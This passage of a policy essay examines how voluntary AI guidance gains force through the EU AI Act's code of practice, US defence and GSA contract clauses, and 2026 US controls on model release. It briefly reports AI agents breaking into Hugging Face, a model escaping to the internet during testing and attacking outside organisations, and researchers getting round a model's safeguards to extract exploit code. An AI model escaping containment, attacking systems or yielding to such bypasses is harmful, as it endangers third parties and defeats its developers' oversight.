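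If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself through an implementing act. Following these gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a company that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards covered high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but not general-purpose models. It must request a standard for those models before it can use Article 41 for them.

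| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect | Position for general-purpose models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Independent experts, with companies and others | Signatories may rely on it to show compliance | In use since August 2025 |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standards bodies | Presumption of conformity | Apparently none |
| Common specification (Article 41) | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | Apparently none |
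| Common rules (Article 56(9)) | The Commission | Binding on every provider | Available only if the code proves inadequate |

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

Drafting began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to Portugal Global, Portugal's trade agency. The experts chaired four working groups, published three drafts and collected written comments on each. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the third draft, on which participants could comment until 30 March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, after the act's deadline of 2 May. By early August, the Commission and the AI Board had declared it adequate.

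The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code creates no binding obligations. Its text describes it as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", a phrase that may matter in the Commission's current cases.

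Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. It listed no Chinese developers, although the AI Act applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU.

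Meta had announced before then that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest as harmful to innovation. xAI must therefore show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

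### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models that were already on the market when the duties began, it has to wait until August 2027.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lays down the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Despite its name, it does not make the code compulsory. It gives the Commission wide access for its evaluations:

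- The Commission can demand the model's weights and source code, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.
- It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.
- In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.
- A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

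The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That is stricter than the act, which requires non-signatories to meet the act's duties and does not mention the code's chapters. If Mätzler is right, the code already has de facto force over companies that refused to sign it.

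The requests did not go to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that the office already had a close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

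The first contested cases concern two incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to its page on the panel.

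Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules yet.

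Both companies signed the code, but it may not determine the outcome of their cases. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers doubt that the act covers incidents during tests. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its use. The code expects signatories to manage risks during development, but it creates no new obligations, so it cannot extend the act to testing if the exemption covers that testing.

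The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Virkkunen said in 2026 that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported.

### How institute guidance could enter

Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to evaluate their models rigorously, with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is correct for the test the company ran, without errors of method. It is externally valid if it fairly reflects how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if others can repeat the test under the same conditions and get consistent results.

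The appendix does not specify how many questions a test needs or which records someone would need to repeat it. The Network's best practice document gives advice on both. The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, so its staff would find it hard to dismiss an evaluation that followed advice they had helped to agree on, and they might well ask a company why it ignored that advice.

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", which changes when experts publish something better. New guidance from the Network can therefore influence what the AI Office expects as soon as it appears, without a reference clause. The effect is similar to that of a dynamic reference, except that the guidance is only evidence of the state of the art. However, the code's glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, so a company that fully followed the Network's document might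 still not have done enough.

The guidance could also bind the people who test models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the Network wrote its document for outside evaluators like these. The Commission could now make following the document a condition of their appointment, without consulting any developer. The code also requires signatories to use independent external evaluators in many cases, and a signatory could put the same condition in its contract with them.

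Copying the advice into the code would be more durable. Article 56(8) directs the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes, and the instruction to consider international approaches gives the office a reason to consult the Network's work. In September 2026, the Commission's page on the code still carried the July 2025 text. Between revisions, signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently in a Signatory Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The taskforce could agree, for instance, that a signatory must always keep tuning questions out of the reported score. Such an agreement would not amend the code, but a signatory that departed from it would have to explain why to the AI Office, which supervises signatories.

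Article 56 does not settle whether a company that signed one version must follow the next. It is safest to assume that a revision binds only the companies that accept it. The code could therefore lose some signatories if a revision goes much further than the 2025 text.

### A signatory's test, judged against the guidance

Suppose a signatory has a 400-question test of hacking knowledge and has promised in its framework to add extra protection against misuse to any model that scores above 60%. In October 2026 a new model answers 216 questions (54%) correctly, and the company releases it without the extra protection. The AI Office asks for the records and finds three departures from the Network's advice.

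The company tuned its prompts on the same 400 questions that produced the score. This is a flaw in internal validity, but in a test for a dangerous ability, an inflated score overstates the risk, which is the safer error. The AI Office would have little reason to act on this flaw alone.

The company's decision to leave the safeguards on matters far more. The model refused 60 questions, and the company counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model got 63.5% of the other 340 questions right, which is above the threshold. An attacker who got around the refusals could use that ability, so the reported 54% has poor external validity. Against the Network's advice, the company neither recorded nor justified its decision. Appendix 3 separately requires signatories to match a realistic attacker's efforts to draw out the model's abilities.

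With 340 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The records show that the company had no sound basis for treating the model as under the threshold, but they do not prove that it is over, because the true figure could be 59%.

The company also kept no record of the model's settings, so the AI Office cannot repeat the test to find out. This lack of reproducibility is the easiest of the three failures for the office to prove.

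The office would have to argue that the evaluation infringed Article 55, because the Network's document has no legal force of its own. It would cite Appendix 3 to show what the company had promised, and the document as evidence of what competent evaluators were doing in October 2026. The company might answer that the document leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. That answer is reasonable for the split between question sets but weak for the missing records, which would have taken almost no effort to keep.

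The Commission would probably start by asking the company to repeat the test with the safeguards off. If the company refused, Article 101 would allow a fine for the refusal as well as for the original infringement. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

A company that had not signed the code would have to show that its own methods were adequate, and a test that followed the Network's document would be good evidence of that. The guidance may be more useful to Meta, which has not signed, than to some signatories, because Meta needs a respected text other than the code to cite.

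### Whether a code can become part of EU law

The Court of Justice of the EU has ruled twice that harmonised standards, which private bodies write and companies need not follow, are part of EU law.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder sued its supplier after the floors of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The crushed rock under them contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a European harmonised one, so the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard. The Court held that it could because the Commission had requested the standard under a directive and supervised its preparation, and because the standard gained legal effects once the Commission had published its reference in the Official Journal. The Court added that the presumption in the directive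 did not bind a national judge deciding, under a contract of sale, whether the goods were of acceptable quality.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards are part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

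Some of this reasoning applies to the code of practice. The AI Act provides for the code, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission assessed the result. The code has legal effects, since signatories can rely on it to show compliance with the Act and the Commission must consider it when setting fines.

But no publication in the Official Journal gives companies that follow the code a presumption of conformity, and such publication was central to *James Elliott*. Parliament and the Council have since written into the Omnibus that codes have limited legal effect. The Court would therefore probably not treat the code as part of EU law, but it could still consult the code. A company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Judges deciding what Article 55 requires in such a case would find it natural to look at what the industry's largest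 companies had agreed to do.

The two rulings matter more for the harmonised standards that may replace the code. If CEN and CENELEC copied the Network's advice on testing into such a standard, the copied text would become EU law, and the Court could interpret it for all 27 member states. The other governments in the Network would have no say in that interpretation.

The legal position would be less certain if a standard or statute merely cited the document. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022), the Court accepted that a tobacco directive could refer to ISO standards not published in the Official Journal, but held that such standards bind the public at large only once they are published there. They can still bind companies that have access to the official text. The Network's document is free to read, so a developer would have difficulty claiming not to know what it says.

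### Objections to the code

Critics of the code say that the companies it governs had too much influence over it. Model providers took part in the drafting and had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. They also had leverage that no other participant had, because the code would have been of little use if the largest developers refused to sign it. The experts kept some demands that companies disliked, such as external evaluation, and complaints from Meta and xAI suggest that industry did not dictate the text. But companies can bargain again at every revision, and signatories can now threaten to withdraw.

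It is harder to say whether the code is legitimate, because no parliament voted on it. Its defenders reply that elected legislators passed the duties, that the code adds none and that any company may comply in another way. This defence holds only if companies can actually use those other ways. If the AI Office measures non-signatories against the code chapter by chapter, thirteen experts have in practice written rules for the whole market. By removing the implementing act, the Omnibus also removed the vote member states would have held on approving the code.

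Importing the Network's guidance would add to the problem, because eight of the Network's ten members are governments outside the EU. One is the US, whose institute has a mandate to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The EU would have to make sure that the influence of non-EU members did not weaken the advice that reached European law through the Network. It would help if the EU consulted the public on each borrowed passage and the AI Office published its reasons for adopting or rejecting the Network's wording.

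The EU's experience with high-risk systems is a reason not to wait for harmonised standards, though some prefer them for their established procedure and stronger presumption of conformity. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late, and the Omnibus postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI that is part of products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates. Their supporting code took a little over nine months to write, and the Commission could impose fines 22 months after drafting began.

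## Government contracts: how NIST security guidance came to bind defence suppliers

A government can also make guidance binding by writing it into its purchasing contracts. Every company that wants the business then has to follow it, and no legislature needs to vote. The Pentagon has done this since 2015 with a NIST publication on computer security. Companies accused of breaking the terms have paid millions of dollars in settlements, but the Pentagon has never checked most of its suppliers.

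### A NIST publication becomes a contract term

NIST issued Special Publication 800-171 in June 2015. It lists what organisations outside government should do to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of an aircraft part. NIST cannot give orders to companies, so the publication was not legally binding on its own.

Two months later the Department of Defense cited it in DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard contract clause in the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause requires suppliers that hold such information to implement the publication's requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and put the same terms into their contracts with subcontractors that handle the information. Companies protested that they needed more time, and the department gave them until 31 December 2017.

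Guidance rarely becomes binding this fast, and the publication's wording helps explain the speed. NIST wrote it as a list of short requirements for agencies to use in contracts. One of them is "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts". A companion guide from 2018 divides this into two checks: whether the company has decided how to limit the attempts, and whether it has put that decision into practice. An assessor can complete both quickly, but could not check most of the Network's best practice document that way.

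### Suppliers that graded themselves

In the early years, most suppliers simply signed the clause. The Pentagon's inspector general examined a group of them in 2019 and found basic security failures. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and some had not fixed known vulnerabilities. The inspector general did not pick the companies at random, so the audit can't be used to estimate the industry's compliance rate.

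From November 2020, suppliers had to report a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it does not meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. A company with no multifactor authentication loses five points. Most companies worked out the score themselves.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

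The government had used the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War against defrauding the state. It turns a broken contract term into something much more expensive:

1. The clause makes NIST's requirements part of the contract.
2. The supplier tells the government that it meets them, or keeps quiet about the gaps, and sends its invoices.
3. If the supplier knew that it was misrepresenting its security, or recklessly ignored the truth, the invoices may count as false claims.
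4. The supplier then owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

An insider can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent company RTX and the firm Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations of poor security on an internal system that Raytheon had used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts.

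Whistleblowers started both cases. If no insider speaks up, the government may never learn that a score is wrong. The act also does not apply to a company that honestly misunderstood a requirement, although its customer can still enforce the contract.

### Outside checks, and their suspension

The Pentagon had already decided that it could not rely on suppliers' own claims of compliance. In early 2020 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which approved private assessors would examine suppliers. It simplified the programme in 2021 and issued the final purchasing rule on 10 September 2025. CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November that year (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The Pentagon estimated that about 338,000 firms would eventually need some level of certification.

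The programme has three levels. According to SecurityWeek, the original timetable would have introduced outside assessments from November 2026 and the highest level a year later.

| Level | Requirements | Who was to check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for basic contract information | 15 | The supplier | In force |
| 2, for controlled unclassified information | 110, all from SP 800-171 | An outside assessor for most contracts, otherwise the supplier | Self-assessment only |
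| 3, for information that well-resourced hackers are likely to target | The same 110, plus 24 from a second NIST publication | Government assessors | Suspended |

Level 2 lets a company leave some requirements unmet at first if it scores at least 88 points, or 80% of the maximum, and closes the gaps within 180 days. But it can postpone few requirements worth more than one point. Multifactor authentication is worth five and can't be postponed, so a supplier that met every other requirement would fail despite scoring 105.

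On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside assessments, four months before they were due to become a general condition of new contracts. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses and a shortage of assessors, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). Under a memo issued that day, officials had to remove the requirement from invitations to bid and existing contracts, according to Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. The head of the Small Business Administration put the number of small businesses affected at over 100,000 and the cost at up to nearly $600,000, GovCon Wire reported.

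The shortage is plausible, since there were only around 100 third-party assessors in May. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the Pentagon needed thousands. If a third of the 338,000 firms needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 100 assessors would have to complete about 375 a year.

Matthew Travis, chief executive of the body that accredits the assessors, argues that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment has already failed. He has an obvious interest in third-party verification, but the 2019 audit and MORSECORP's 246-point error support his claim about self-assessment. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC and later served as the Pentagon's chief information officer, also opposes any loosening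 of the standard.

Most of the companies that answered the Pentagon's request for comments disagree. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is weak evidence about security, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. By late October the Pentagon's review group had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports, but the requirement for outside assessments does not appear to have returned.

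The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) confirms that suppliers must still meet NIST's requirements under the 2015 clause and assess themselves, and that the government will carry out some assessments of its own. The law firm Jenner & Block expects the risk of fraud cases to continue and perhaps grow, because the government now depends on suppliers' reports about themselves (*Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*).

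NIST's text became a contractual duty in two months, but the system for checking compliance took more than ten years to build, and the Pentagon then suspended it by memo. An AI institute whose guidance entered contracts would face the same shortage of assessors, and probably a worse one, because far fewer people can judge an evaluation of a frontier model than can check a password policy.

### The fight over Revision 3

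The 2015 clause required suppliers to follow whichever edition of SP 800-171 was in effect when the department invited bids, unless the contracting officer authorised another. New editions therefore applied automatically to new contracts, but a supplier with an existing contract could keep to the old one.

This worked until spring 2024, when NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which would be expensive for suppliers to meet. On 2 May the department told its contracting officers to use a changed clause that names Revision 2, and Mondaq notes that the change lasts until the department rescinds it. NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May, according to Clark Hill. Without the change, every supplier bidding on a new contract from that day would have had to meet the new edition with no transition period.

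The law firm Wiley, in *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), describes this as the department retaking control over the security requirements in its contracts. Suppliers welcomed it. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, warned in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD's "Just-in-Time" Class Deviation* (2024) that moving to Revision 3 would be "a significant undertaking for the industry". Revision 3 regroups the requirements and leaves blanks for agencies to fill in, such as how many failed logins a system should allow. The department had not filled them in when Revision 3 came out.

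The CMMC rules also name Revision 2, because federal rules on incorporation by reference require them to specify an edition. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, noted in August that the Pentagon was still using Revision 2. Defence suppliers must therefore follow a text from February 2020 that NIST has since replaced.

The original wording would work only slightly better for AI guidance than naming a fixed edition. Suppose the Pentagon bought a model in 2027 under a five-year contract that required testing under the NIST guidance current at the time. Unless the contracting officer authorised a newer edition, the supplier could keep using the 2027 methods until 2032, even on models that barely resembled the one it first sold. A contract could avoid this by requiring each new model to meet the guidance current on its release date. The supplier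 would probably charge more for agreeing to follow guidance that had not yet been written.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and the failed privacy bill

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework gained force through orders to federal agencies. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. It organises security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

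Liu (2026) uses the framework's later history as the main example in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Inspectors general already audited each agency's security every year. In 2016, the essay notes, officials quietly rearranged the audit questions under the framework's five headings. Agencies therefore had to think in the framework's terms before anyone ordered them to use it.

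In May 2017, Executive Order 13800 required every agency head to use NIST's framework "or any successor document". A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' spending plans, gave agencies 90 days to report how they were using it. An agency that did badly risked having OMB question or cut its technology budget. Because the order covered successor documents, it was a dynamic reference, and NIST's 2024 edition replaced the old one without a new order.

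The process took a little over three years and bound no private company. Liu says that the framework then spread to companies through government contracts, and to state law through acts that protect businesses after a data breach. However, the main defence contract clause cites SP 800-171, not the framework, so suppliers' duties under that clause do not explain why other companies adopted the framework.

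Liu contrasts this success with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a list of seven principles that the Obama administration published in 2012. The administration said it would work with Congress to make them law, and in 2015 it released a draft bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry called the draft excessive, privacy groups complained about loopholes and its effect on stronger state laws, and no member of Congress introduced it.

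Liu attributes the difference to the government's control over the organisations that had to change. The president could direct agencies, and the government could set terms for its suppliers. But the government was not Facebook's customer and did not pay for Google's computers, so only Congress could bind those companies. Liu concludes that AI is closer to cybersecurity, because the government is already a major buyer of AI and companies want federal contracts for the reputation they bring. Liu recommends the same path for Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary review of models before release.

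The defence example fits the distinction well, but two cases can't prove a rule, and regulating the whole economy at once, as in the privacy bill, is also a harder task. The distinction doesn't settle how much AI developers need the government's business. A maker of missile parts has few other customers, whereas a developer of general-purpose models can sell to almost any company.

### What federal rules on buying AI require

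Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 set the general rules for how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). Agencies must, for example, test "high-impact" systems before using them and assess their effects. Both memoranda appear to be in force, but they predate CAISI, and neither appears to make a NIST text compulsory.

A third OMB memorandum, from December 2025, follows an executive order against "ideological biases" in models that the government buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the memorandum imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and required agencies to revise their purchasing policies. Like any OMB memorandum, it applies to companies only through their contracts with agencies.

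The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, has drafted a clause that would apply directly to sellers. The first version of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 6 March, would have required a seller to provide, on request, documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". This requirement was undemanding, because the seller would have had to hand over only existing documents and the framework leaves most decisions about risk to the organisation that uses it.

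Another part of the draft might have given an institute's guidance more influence. It allowed the government to test the model at any time with its own benchmarks, keep its methods secret, and suspend use of the model until the seller fixed any problems. If officials had followed NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in these tests, the guidance would have affected which models the government kept using, even though no seller had a duty to follow it. According to Tech Jack Solutions, GSA and CAISI announced a joint effort to improve how the government evaluates AI for purchase.

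GSA had planned to add the clause to its main group of contracts within weeks, but delayed this after protests from industry (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). On 17 June it published a narrower draft, open for comment until 3 August. The draft covers only large language models that process government data, and it exempts those built into common products such as word processors.

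It also divides the companies behind an AI product into four roles that match NIST's framework: the developer of the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role has its own duties, which the main contractor must pass on. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that these duties would reach developers that have no contract with the government. For instance, a small software firm selling an agency a tool built on another company's model would have to get that company to accept a developer's duties or find a different model.

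One duty in the June draft could discourage developers from following foreign guidance. A contractor would have to disclose whether anyone had modified or configured the model to comply with laws or policies other than those of the US federal government, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A developer that had changed its model to comply with the EU's AI Act would presumably have to report it, and the wording may also cover changes made for California's SB 53. The draft does not forbid such changes, but a company could reasonably wonder whether the government disapproves of them.

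GSA described the June text as a way to gather feedback before any further action, and it does not appear to have adopted the clause since.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address risks such as model theft and deliberately corrupted training data. The act names NIST's 800 series of security publications and CMMC as foundations, and provides for adding the framework to the defence purchasing rules. The requirement is in force, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a finished framework, and it has suspended much of CMMC.

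| Rule | NIST or CAISI guidance it names | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memoranda of April 2025 | Apparently none as a requirement | Agencies | In force |
| OMB memorandum of December 2025 | Apparently none as a requirement | Agencies, and sellers through their contracts | In force |
| GSA's AI clause | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for documents (March draft) and for the roles of suppliers (June draft) | Sellers, and through them the developers of the models | Draft |
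| Section 1513 | NIST's 800 series, as a foundation | The Pentagon, and later its AI suppliers | Law in force, framework apparently unfinished |

None of these rules requires a developer to follow CAISI's guidance on testing. The GSA clause comes closest to applying to frontier developers. The framework under section 1513 would probably be more strictly binding, but it concerns the security of AI systems, not the measurement of their capabilities.

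### When the customer wants fewer safeguards

Government contracts make guidance binding only if the government wants suppliers to follow it. In early 2026 the Pentagon instead wanted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to give up some of its safeguards. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

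Courts have disagreed on whether it could do so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made two parallel designations under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

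The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Safety guidance could well advise developers to keep such an ability, for instance so that they can correct a model that behaves dangerously after release. A developer that followed this advice might then have trouble selling to the Pentagon.

GSA's March draft appeared soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and provided that a model "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the seller's discretionary policies. It did not require sellers to retrain their models, but a seller could not have enforced its own ban on surveillance, for example, where the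 surveillance was lawful. The draft would thus have required paperwork in line with NIST's framework while stopping sellers from applying some of the limits they had set to manage risk.

The June draft restricts the licence to the work described in the contract and to the model's commercially available features. That makes it easier for a developer to keep its usual safeguards, although an agency could still ask for different terms.

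### What a contract cannot reach

Contract terms do not bind a developer that does not sell to the government, directly or through others. When a developer does sell to the government, the effect on its other customers depends on whether they get the same model. If they do, a test that the developer runs for the Pentagon also gives it information about the model that hospitals and schools use. If the developer builds a separate version for the government, the contract may improve only that version.

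Strict terms also raise the prices the government pays or reduce the number of bidders. The Pentagon suspended outside assessments partly because it believed they were driving away innovative firms that were already in the defence business. An AI company with little government revenue could more easily stop selling to the government.

A new administration can remove what the last one wrote into purchasing policy. In 2024 the Biden administration issued two OMB memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it, and the first encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's AI framework. The Trump administration replaced both in April 2025, about six months after the purchasing memorandum was issued. Liu concedes that such documents are "easily canceled with a signature".

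Signed contracts are harder to undo, since changing them normally requires the supplier's agreement or a price adjustment. A clause in the purchasing regulations also lasts longer than a memorandum, because the government usually has to consult the public before changing it. The 2015 defence clause has survived three changes of president. Even so, the Pentagon changed the edition of the NIST guidance that the clause required overnight in 2024, and stopped outside assessments just as quickly in 2026. Both changes were a relief to suppliers, and companies rarely sue to keep a requirement that burdens them.

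### Purchasing by other members of the Network

Other members of the Network also use contracts to enforce security guidance. Since October 2014 the UK government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for certain contracts, such as those that involve handling personal information. It had launched the scheme, which certifies basic protections like firewalls and software updates, only four months earlier. British purchasing guidance on AI lets officials ask bidders how they use the technology, but does not appear to require suppliers to follow anything the AI Security Institute has published.

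Japan's defence ministry had already modelled its contract standard on NIST SP 800-171 when Canada began, in March 2025, to introduce a certification programme for defence suppliers based on a Canadian version of the publication. The Canadian version follows Revision 3, while the Pentagon requires an older revision, so a company that supplies both Canada and the United States may have to meet both.

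## Control over model release: the US review of 2026 and China's registration system

Purchasing terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government, but an authority that can keep a model off the market has power over every developer. It can make a voluntary text compulsory in practice without a reference clause, because companies that want to avoid delay will follow whatever document officials use to judge new models.

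A delay can cost a developer more than a fine. Suppose a developer has revenue of $500 million a year, the threshold in California's SB 53, and earns half of it from one model. Eighteen days without that model would cost about $12 million, while the act caps fines at $1 million per violation.

In June 2026 the US government forced two commercial models off the market and delayed the release of another, using criteria it had not published. China has required many public AI services to register since 2023, and the registration checklist is published.

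### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

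Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. A draft of the order asked for up to 90 days before public release, but industry objected that this would slow down products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

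Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not ban licensing, because section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the US, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

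Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Wilfully ignoring one is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

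Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. This account comes from the company under suspicion, but the Commerce Department has published no analysis contradicting it.

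Two and a half weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

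Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the government's testers. It described this as partly a continuation of existing work. The executive order calls early access voluntary, but Anthropic promised it while the government controlled whether its newest models could return.

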